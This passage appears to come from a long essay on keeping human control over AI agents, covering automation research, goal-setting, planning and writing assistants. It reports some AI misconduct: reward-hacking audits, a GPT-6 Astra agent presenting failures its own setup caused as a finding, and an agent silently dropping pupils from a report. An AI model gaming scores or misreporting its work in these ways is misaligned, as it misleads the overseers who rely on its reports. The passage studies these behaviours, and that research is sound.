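For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. To find it, one takes every possible pair of conditions and counts those in which the more automated condition also ranked higher for performance (C) and those in which it ranked lower (D). If there are no ties:

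τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

An experiment with manual, partly automated and fully automated conditions has three pairs of conditions to compare. If performance improves with each increase in automation, tau is (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1. If one pair is reversed, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33, and if all three are reversed, it is −1. Ties require a correction. Tau measures how consistently performance rises or falls with automation, not by how much.

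The averages across experiments were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

Without ties, a tau of +0.509 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three out of four pairs, and a tau of −0.337 would mean that it did worse in about two out of three. Both results were statistically significant, though the one for situation awareness only barely was. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments behind that result, rose in two and showed no effect in four.

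"Performance after it fails" here covers only cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. The school-meals agent kept working but produced a wrong result. That is closer to what the researchers counted under situation awareness, a measure that combined direct questions about what people knew with errors such as following incorrect advice without noticing. The evidence that more automation makes people miss a defect that gives no warning is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them worse at taking over.

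#### Crossing from analysis to action

The harm appeared most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, and someone who has just made a choice knows what it depended on.

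The evidence behind the −0.90 is limited. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six tested people after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Overlapping teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors ran both experiments. The meta-analysis team also found the pattern by searching the data afterwards for something that might explain the differences between studies, so it is better treated as a promising hypothesis than as an established threshold.

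If the hypothesis is right, people should keep some of the choices about what to do, and can let a machine collect and analyse the information. The agent in the school-meals job could have found the lists, compared them and reported that 120 pupils were missing from the second one. The official would then have spent perhaps a minute deciding whether to count them, and would have known that the leavers existed and how the report treated them.

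The same reasoning counts against keeping work just to stay busy. An official who typed out the tables by hand would do more of the task but make none of the choices. In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring both benefits and drawbacks, and it found no moderate level that gave the benefits alone. A person who keeps more choices should therefore expect to give up some speed or accuracy while the agent is working well.

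### The nuclear-simulator dispute

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that these experiments were weak evidence about complex professional work. Only four of the experiments used anyone else, and one of those had military personnel doing tasks outside their expertise. Across the four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, made no difference for air traffic controllers or in one of the military studies, and was associated with worse performance in the other military study.

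In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The experiment compared manual testing of the plant's pressure relief system with testing at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

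Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the helping system itself fails, for instance by suggesting a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. More help from a working system could well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

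They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

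The objection about the valve is convincing, and it matters for AI agents too. An agent may help an official find mistakes in the schools' records and still leave the official unable to find the agent's own mistakes. But flaws in the nuclear study do not show that experts suffer from the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues accept this and call the question open. For now, the trade-off has reasonable support in simple laboratory tasks and little in complex work by trained professionals.

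### Pilots and weapon release

Few experiments have changed only who makes the final decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) did this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct any abnormal readings on five lights and four gauges, and attack ground targets. Flying and watching the instruments were always manual, while targeting could be manual, partly automated or fully automated.

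Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, but the pilot had to confirm these choices and release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Each pilot flew one six-minute trial in each automated condition, with four-minute manual trials before, between and after them. In both automated trials, the computer selected the wrong weapon for the last target.

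Pilots who kept control of weapon release responded to abnormal lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. But they followed the flight path less accurately. Pilots' workload ratings did not differ. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release and, more generally, that people should keep direct control of the most critical parts of a task.

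The conclusion may be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The faster responses were to the instruments and had nothing to do with whether the right weapon was fired. Pilots noticed nearly all of the computer's wrong choices, even under full automation. They had good reason to pay attention, since Hancock had told them they would have to say how many targets the system had correctly destroyed. The trials were also short and the pilots performed almost perfectly, which left little room for a difference to appear.

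Hancock attributes the faster responses to where pilots could look. When the computer could fire by itself, they had to keep watching the middle of the screen in case it did something wrong. When nothing could happen without their consent, they could look elsewhere. An approval step before an irreversible action may therefore free people from constant watching. The experiment does not establish that having to approve an action makes people judge it better. Studies of people approving AI agents' work provide more direct evidence on that question.

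### From control rooms to text and code

Practitioners already apply this research to AI agents. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation*, for example, uses Bainbridge's paper to examine white-collar work in which a person monitors the agents doing it. Some of the findings transfer well, but reports and programs differ from power stations in important ways.

The findings on attention probably also apply to people who supervise AI agents. A person who supervises an agent while doing other work divides their attention much as the participants in the 1993 experiment did, and they have little reason to look closely if the agent has done well for months. Bainbridge's point about knowledge should also hold, because people come to understand a dataset or a program partly by working with it, as they do with a chemical process.

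People who supervise AI agents mostly don't face the time pressure that pilots do. A pilot may have seconds to take over, but a report can usually wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The official could have stopped, opened both lists and counted, though a thorough check might have used up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Organisations that demand quick approval of everything an agent produces create the same time pressure again.

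Failures are often harder to see in text and code than in physical systems. When a cooling system fails, the temperature eventually rises whether or not anyone understands why. Some software errors are also obvious because the program crashes or a test fails. But the wrong attendance figure will never set off an alarm, and the data-analysis agent DS-STAR delivered a normal-looking result in most of its failures. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but that is difficult to achieve when the system does not detect that it has failed.

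An average tau from short experiments with flight and process simulations cannot predict how many errors an editor or programmer will miss. The boundary between analysis and action also depends on whose decision is being considered. For the council, the whole report is analysis, because the council will decide what to do about school meals. But to produce that analysis, the agent had to choose hundreds of small actions, and one of them, dropping the leavers, reversed the result. A rule that AI may analyse but people must decide would have allowed the agent to do this.

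Operators in a control room also know what to look for, because engineers have set target values for temperature and pressure that a display can show next to the actual readings. The official's short request to the agent did not specify which pupils to count, so even a careful reader could not have found the error by comparing the report with the request.

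## Keeping the goal

Setting an agent's goal carefully can prevent errors, but it may not be enough to keep people in control of the work. One more sentence in the request, such as "Count everyone enrolled on the first day of school", could have prevented the error in the school-meals report. Existing guidance gives some support to the idea that people can control an agent by setting its goal. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum framework that reserves direction-setting, judgement and accountability for people.

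### What setting a goal involves

Setting a goal means deciding what to do, why, and what counts as done. In the school-meals job, the task is to find out whether free meals raised attendance, because the council has to decide about the programme. The work is done when the comparison covers every pupil who started the year and the council can safely act on it.

An official can type a request without setting its goal. The official might copy the question from a councillor's email, in which case the council set the goal. Or the official might ask the agent what would be worth studying and accept its first suggestion, deciding very little themselves.

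A request can also contain only part of a goal. "Did attendance rise?" specifies what to find out, but not the reason or the standard. Including the reason can help an agent fill gaps. If the agent knows that the council may offer free meals to every pupil in the city, it has some grounds for counting the pupils who later left.

### The argument for keeping only the goal

Whoever sets the goal controls the work, on this view, because four things are true:

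1. People can state the goal before the work starts.
2. The goal settles the choices that matter.
3. The agent follows the goal.
4. The goal remains the person's own.

Together these would satisfy the tracking condition, since the person's reasons would be in the goal and the agent's work would respond to them. The arrangement would also be convenient, because a person can write a good paragraph in ten minutes but can't follow an agent through hundreds of steps. Managers direct their staff in much the same way, although employees usually know a lot about what their employer wants without being told.

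### Stating the goal in advance

The question "Did attendance rise?" doesn't specify how to count pupils who left. If the official had added "Count everyone enrolled on the first day", an agent that followed the instruction would not have reported a gain of 2.0 points. The instruction takes seconds to write, but to know it is needed, the official has to expect some pupils to leave and guess that the agent might drop them from the count.

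Even the longer instruction is open to interpretation. Suppose the leavers left halfway through the year, on average, and attended 60% of school days until then. The agent could count each pupil once, as in the earlier calculation, or count each school day once, which would give a leaver half the weight of a pupil who stayed.

| | In the programme | Outside the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
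| Each pupil counts once | 88.8% | 89.4% | −0.6 points |
| Each school day counts once | (900 × 92 + 50 × 60) ÷ 950 = 90.3% | (980 × 90 + 10 × 60) ÷ 990 = 89.7% | +0.6 points |

Both methods include everyone enrolled on the first day, but they produce opposite results. The official is interested in pupils and would want each to count once. Few people would think to write that down before seeing the two results side by side.

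People often finish defining a goal while the work is under way. The coding sessions that Anthropic analysed typically had about four turns, in which the person wrote a prompt and the agent acted on it. Anthropic's example of an expert user is an accountant who has never programmed in Python. The accountant tells the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and also catches an unusual case that the script gets wrong at the end of the month. The exact rules were valuable, but the accountant still had to see the script at work to find the problem.

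Knowing what to ask for seems to help. Among sessions with the same kind of work and the same estimated value, those by people rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic's classifier based these ratings partly on how precisely people framed their directions and what they asked the agent to verify. This doesn't prove that precise goals caused the success, since people who know a subject well also do other things better, such as correcting the agent.

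If the person does not specify what counts as done, the agent has to set its own standard. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) observed this in a benchmark of AI research tasks where a model designs experiments to get the highest possible score. Normally the model could see how its attempts scored on a dataset meant for measuring progress. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also created a version that hid the data, the scores and the scoring rule.

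The two models tested on this version built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Hiding the rule roughly halved the models' efficiency in using computing time relative to human experts, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. An agent with a vague goal can evidently make steady progress by a measure that it invented and the person never saw.

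### Choices hidden in execution

In Anthropic's sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. To calculate these shares, the classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each to the user or the agent.

These shares show who decides, but not whether the person has enough control, because they give every decision the same weight. Suppose the classifier found ten planning decisions and fifty execution decisions in the school-meals job, and the official had made all ten planning decisions. The official's share of the planning would be 100%, far above average, but the agent could still have dropped the leavers in one of the fifty execution decisions. The classifier might not have listed that choice, since it works from the transcript and neither side had discussed it. A person who makes only 5% of the execution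 decisions may also have plenty of control if those are the ones that matter.

Anthropic's measure of success could also count misleading work as a success. A session is a verified success if a classifier judges that the person achieved what they set out to do and there is at least one clear sign of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The misleading report might have qualified if the official had replied "Perfect, thank you". Anthropic notes that it cannot observe what happens to the work afterwards.

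The analysis suggests that users who leave planning decisions to the agent also tend to step in less often. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People who run agents without any conversation presumably have even fewer chances to correct a goal.

Some steps that look like just carrying out the goal change it. Wu and colleagues describe a social survey that participants in a workshop on AI and work used as an example. Human researchers would define the purpose and main questions, decide how to weight and interpret the answers, and approve the final coding (sorting the answers into categories). An AI interviewer would reword questions where necessary, choose follow-up questions and do a first round of coding.

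Suppose a city uses this method to find out why pupils miss school, and the approved question is "What kept your child at home last month?" When a parent hesitates, the AI interviewer rephrases it as "Was your child ill?" Some parents will say yes because it is the easiest answer, so the survey will record more illness and less bullying. Each rewording is small, but together they would make the results partly reflect which reason the interviewer mentioned, not just why pupils were absent.

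Wu and colleagues conclude that the AI interviewer becomes part of the measuring instrument, and that a researcher's final sign-off gives little assurance if they can't assess how the evidence was produced. They recommend that researchers write the interview protocol and do some of the initial coding themselves, because people who start from an AI's version tend to stay close to it. They also recommend recording the questions each respondent received and comparing them with the approved ones.

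The survey is a worked example that nobody has carried out, so it isn't evidence of how often an AI interviewer would distort the answers. Human interviewers reword questions too, and Wu and colleagues propose a pilot comparing a fixed questionnaire, a human interviewer and an AI interviewer to show whether the AI is any worse. Still, the example is a good reason to doubt that a goal determines the choices that matter. To keep the goal of a survey, people must keep some control over how its questions may change. Wu and colleagues' general rule therefore leaves decisions about both goals and validity to people. The rule also depends on how verifiable and reversible the work is and what is at stake.

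A person could try to write all such choices into the goal. The goal for the school-meals report would then specify the groups, the measure of attendance, the treatment of leavers and the weighting. That would make it largely a plan for the work, and the official would be controlling the work's structure as well as its aim.

### Following the goal

Current agents follow explicit rules fairly well, at least when the rules are clear and someone enforces them. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search every run for reward hacking, which means getting a score in a way the task forbids, and they manually confirmed each case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Elsewhere in the experiment, the most common violation was training on the data meant for measuring progress, which every task explicitly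 prohibited.

The result may not carry over to an ordinary office. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to careful prompts and to tasks they designed to be hard to cheat on. An official who types a two-line request has taken neither precaution. The auditor may also have missed some violations, although it had access to all the transcripts and logs.

An agent can also do what someone asked and still miss the point of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their text output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. The agent treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although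 its own setup had caused them.

The agent ran an experiment and reported a finding, but the purpose was to learn about the models, and an experiment reveals very little about a model's abilities if the model runs out of space before it can answer. A researcher who kept that purpose in mind would have had a reason to question the finding. Stating the purpose in the request might also have helped the agent, but an agent can be told the right purpose and still misread its own results.

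### Whether the goal stays the person's own

An agent that helps someone set a goal also influences the instructions it will later receive. If the official asks for help with the research question, the agent might suggest "How much did free school meals raise attendance?", which assumes that attendance rose. An official who adopts the question may regard it as their own and not notice the assumption.

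Experiments with writing assistants show that such influence is possible, though they concern opinions rather than goals. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling these writers, the researchers had set up the assistant to argue to some of them that social media is good and to others that it is bad.

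People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction. The writers' views also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

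Some of the effect on the posts came from people accepting suggestions to finish quickly, since those who spent the least time on the task moved the most towards the assistant's position. But people who spent four to six minutes on roughly five sentences also moved towards it. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

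A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The study appeared in March 2026 and covered more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so rejecting an assistant's text does not remove its influence.

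Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people during replays of their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then elaborated on those suggestions. A topic was more likely to end up in the essay if a suggestion about it had appeared on the screen, even after allowing for text the writer had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

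They could edit it, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power over the result, but they did not know that their ideas had been moving towards the assistant's. People may also not use this power much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults received AI-written paragraphs based on opinions they had given and were told to edit each one until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate enough, so the low figure does not by itself show that people had lost control of what they were saying.

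These findings may not apply fully to AI agents. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, and it offered suggestions every time the writer paused. An agent that receives a finished goal and works on it alone has fewer opportunities to influence the person who set it. People also get many of their goals from colleagues and books, and those goals are still considered their own. But someone who knows that a colleague always favours a certain explanation can allow for it, and most of the writers in these experiments did not know that their assistant was slanted.

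An easy precaution is to write down the question and the reason for it before asking an agent for ideas. According to Bhat and colleagues, the problem starts when people read suggestions before they have finished thinking. An official who had already written "Did attendance change, and for which pupils?" would be more likely to notice that the agent's version of the question assumes attendance rose.

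### Judgement about what is worth studying

Another reason for people to keep research goals is that they may be better than AI at choosing them. Researchers call this skill research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark measures how well experiments are designed and interpreted, using eight AI research tasks such as training language models and choosing the data for them.

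The model or human expert taking the test describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out, so skill at programming should not matter much. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

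If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about one-thirtieth of the experts' average per run. The multiplier of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence against the idea that only people can decide which experiments to run. But the benchmark fixes the research problem and the measure of success in advance, which Jaffe and Sherburn list as a limitation, so the result is not evidence about choosing goals. Experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated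 an experiment to check.

Models do worse when nobody supplies a clear measure of success. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. An earlier round in October also found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

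Hong and colleagues, however, describe the October results as showing that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. If people kept only the work they do best, Epoch's researchers might let a model propose the question and keep the experiment design for themselves.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of goals. Models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had also judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. But a model that judged better than the researchers would also disagree with them, so the test can't show whether the model or the researchers are right about which research will prove valuable.

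For now, these results support a reasonable case, based on skill, for having people choose research goals. That case may not last long. The best models in Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and in November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%.

The argument from control holds even if the agent is more skilled than the person. Suppose a future agent reliably thinks of better research questions than the official does. It might propose studying whether pupils who live far from school are absent more often, which could well be more informative. But the council has to decide about meals and explain its decision to parents, and even an excellent study of travel distances wouldn't help with that. The official has more control when the agent faithfully answers the official's question about meals, even if that question is dull, than when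 it gives a brilliant answer to a question the city didn't need to ask.

The official can still take suggestions from the agent, and can even adopt its question after understanding it and checking that it serves the council's purpose. But if the official handed over the records and asked the agent to find something interesting, the agent could report on only the pupils who stayed all year, and the official would have no grounds for saying that the other 120 were missing.

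## Keeping the overall structure

An official designs the study, as well as setting its goal, when they tell the agent which groups to compare, how to measure attendance and what to do about people who leave. An overall structure determines what the parts of the work are and how they fit together, and a study design is one example.

| Field | Overall structure | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Outline | The claims, their order and the evidence for each |
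| Software | Architecture | The components, the data each one holds and how they exchange it |
| Research | Study design | Whom to compare, what to measure and how to analyse it |
| Mathematics | Proof outline | The intermediate results and how they combine to give the theorem |

The official could write the design, revise the agent's draft, or read that draft and click "accept". The document might be identical in all three cases. But an official who writes it has to decide which pupils to count, while one who accepts it only has to find nothing wrong with it.

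There is a good case for keeping the structure and delegating the rest. A goal leaves too many choices open, and the individual steps are too numerous to follow, but an outline or design often fits on a page and shows the choices that matter. The person can judge each piece against its place in the structure without redoing the work. Because they understand the structure, they can also explain the work, change it and answer for it. An architect controls a building in much this way without laying bricks, although architects also visit the site.

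This arrangement would fail if the structure did not show an important choice, if a piece could seem to fit but be wrong, or if the person had approved a structure they did not understand.

### How developers plan

Experienced programmers evidently think the structure is worth keeping. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents on tasks of their own choosing, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. Two of the 13 were only fixing errors in existing software. The other 11 were designing something new, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

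One of the developers wanted to let users of a text-annotation program score each annotation from 1 to 4. The plan had three steps: add a score to the stored data, let the number keys set it, and display it on the screen. The developer gave the agent the whole plan but told it to do only the first step. Two others had drawn up plans of 70 steps or more with agents, but never ran more than six steps at a time. The median across the 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt.

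Working in small steps gives a person more control than approving a plan and waiting for the result, because they can check each piece before the next one depends on it. If the school-meals agent had stopped after merging the lists, the official would have had a single table of 1,880 pupils to check.

Besides planning, the developers also checked the agent's work. Nine of them, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the resulting program. Two of these refused to let the agent install additional software.

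The survey respondents disagreed about whether an agent should produce the structure. Thirteen described agents as suitable for high-level planning, such as designing a program's architecture, and 23 described them as unsuitable. Some of the 13 wanted to talk the design through with an agent rather than hand it over. There was more agreement about following a well-defined plan, for which 28 described agents as suitable and 2 as unsuitable.

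Huang and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2025, and newer models may have changed some opinions about planning. They also did not measure whether developers who wrote their own plans caught more errors or produced better software, so the study is good evidence of what experienced people do to stay in control, but not of how well it works.

### Rejected plans and undetected errors

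People seem to take plans more seriously than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic suspects that many users approve these requests by reflex. This is plausible, since a developer may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while a plan usually comes before the work starts, when there is still time to think about it.

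But a rejection rate does not measure how many errors people detect. The detection rate is the share of faulty plans that people reject, and to calculate it one has to know which plans were faulty. Suppose an agent presents 100 plans, 20 of which contain a serious error, and users reject 39. All of the following are possible:

| How users decide | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Detection rate |
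|---|---|---|---|
| They recognise every faulty plan, and dislike some sound ones | 20 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 100% |
| They reject plans at random | About 8 of 20 | About 31 of 80 | 39% |
| They go by taste, and the faulty plans look polished | 2 of 20 | 37 of 80 | 10% |

Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, prefer another method or want more detail. Similarly, a 3% rejection rate for commands would be fine if nearly all commands were safe and users stopped the rest. Anthropic tested whether users stop dangerous commands by showing one to 1,053 testers, but reports no such test for plans. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it was mainly interested in how people handle commands.

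One experiment did test how well people judge plans, and they did badly when the plans were flawed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a simulation in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed, and about half of the participants could edit them. Everyone had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% judged correctly when the original plan was sound, but only 3% to 27% did when it was flawed. Most people apparently trusted any plan that looked reasonable.

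Letting people edit the plans did not improve their average quality. On a five-point scale, the original plans averaged 3.8, while plans in the groups that could change them averaged 3.6 to 3.7, partly because some people made sound plans worse. Editing did help with a currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step although it could carry out only one action per step. With editing, 10% to 13% of people got a correct result, while nobody did without it.

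The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and the participants were paid online workers who had just learned an unusual plan format. Developers who plan software for a living would probably do better. Still, the participants could change the plans but mostly didn't know enough to change them well. The same could be true of some of the Claude Code users who reject 39% of plans.

### Planning together with an agent

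Some systems let people and agents make the plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. The system asks a question if a request is unclear, then lists its proposed steps in ordinary language. The person can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for a new plan, and no work starts until they accept the plan. If the work runs into trouble, the system proposes a new plan and asks for approval again.

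Mozannar and colleagues expect several benefits. A person may notice early that the agent has misunderstood the request, or may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the official charger for a laptop is sold only on the manufacturer's website. People may also be better at planning in some areas, and someone who has agreed to the plan can watch the agent less closely. Watching less closely risks automation complacency, and is safe only if most of what can go wrong would show in the plan.

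When 12 people tried the system, they often edited its plans, usually to add personal preferences. An agent can't guess these, so joint planning helps complete a vague goal. But adding a preference is different from checking whether the plan is sound. Five participants also found that the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step, which makes checking harder. Because they had not foreseen every decision, most participants changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have a set idea and did not adapt when given a new option.

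The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played the user. On 162 test questions, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had access to a plan written by a human. The simulated user also answered the agent's questions and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so better planning accounts for only part of the gain. The result suggests that agents benefit from people who know how to do the task, but it does not show that real users who have a plan would notice when the agent departs from it.

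### Outlines in writing

Writers often see the structure as their own contribution. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that writers consider ideas and planning the most important part of their work when the main purpose is to explain something. When style and voice matter more, they want to control drafting and revision instead. A writer's selection and arrangement of material can also matter for copyright.

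Of 107 academic writers surveyed in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 49 nevertheless used AI for planning. Asking for an outline to start a draft (54%) was somewhat more common than having AI order or reorganise points (46%). The survey classes asking for an outline as shallow use and reorganising points as deep use. This seems reasonable if the points are the writer's own, since the writer then has to decide what to say before the AI suggests where to put it.

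Few studies directly compare outlines made by people with outlines made by AI, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied often reacted to an assistant's suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas. They also saved little time, spending about 250 seconds on an essay compared with 269 without the assistant. The study tested only short continuations, and a complete outline from an AI might have a stronger effect because it lays out the whole text before the writer has considered what to say.

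*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer by separating help with ideas from help with text. In this pilot study, students wrote two essays with AI help for the ideas, the text, both or neither. Confidence rose most among students who got help with ideas and wrote the text themselves. But the study had only 13 students, two of them in that group. Confidence is also a poor measure of control, because people can feel very confident about an argument they have not examined.

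The largest relevant experiment concerns reviewing an AI's plan rather than making one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. They planted an error in three of the plans, either a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan also appeared in the draft.

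Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds of an accurate judgement were about half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45).

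These results are too inconsistent to show that questions about assumptions help people find errors in a plan. They also don't show whether writing the plan themselves would help people more, because no participant did so. It still makes sense to draft an outline before looking at the AI's, for the same reason it makes sense to write down one's own question first, but researchers haven't yet measured how much control this preserves.

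### Blueprints in mathematics

In mathematics, people can sometimes keep the structure of a proof and safely ignore how someone else fills it in. Mathematicians who want a computer to check a long proof often begin with a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into definitions, lemmas (intermediate results) and the final theorem, and records how they depend on each other. Each item gets an exact statement in a computer-checkable language such as Lean. Other people, or an AI system, can then prove a lemma without understanding the whole project, because the statements specify what they may assume and what they have to show.

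A blueprint for the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even could look like this:

- **Definitions:** a whole number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k, and odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
- **Lemma:** (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(j + k + 1) for all whole numbers j and k.
- **Theorem:** the sum of two odd numbers is even.

If an AI system proves the lemma and Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to read the algebra. But suppose the definition required an odd number to equal both 2k + 1 and 2m, for some whole numbers k and m. No number meets this condition, so Lean would accept the theorem because there would be no odd numbers to contradict it. It would also accept a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. A mistake in the structure can therefore make a computer-checked proof worthless, so people who keep a blueprint have to make sure its definitions and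 statements mean what they intend.

Blueprints first helped human volunteers divide up the work, and AI systems have since taken over filling in much of the detail. In 2025, the company Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to complete a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number. Mathematicians had proposed the project and provided an outline. In early 2026, Gauss completed a similar project on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, and mathematicians had written the blueprint for that one too.

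AI systems can also draft blueprints, and a mathematician who accepts one has to check its definitions as carefully as if a stranger had written them.

In other fields, the relationship between the structure and the pieces is rarely this precise. A software test can show that a component does what the architecture requires, but only in the cases it covers. In a report, a paragraph can fit under the heading "Effects on attendance" and still be false.

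### Errors below the level of the plan

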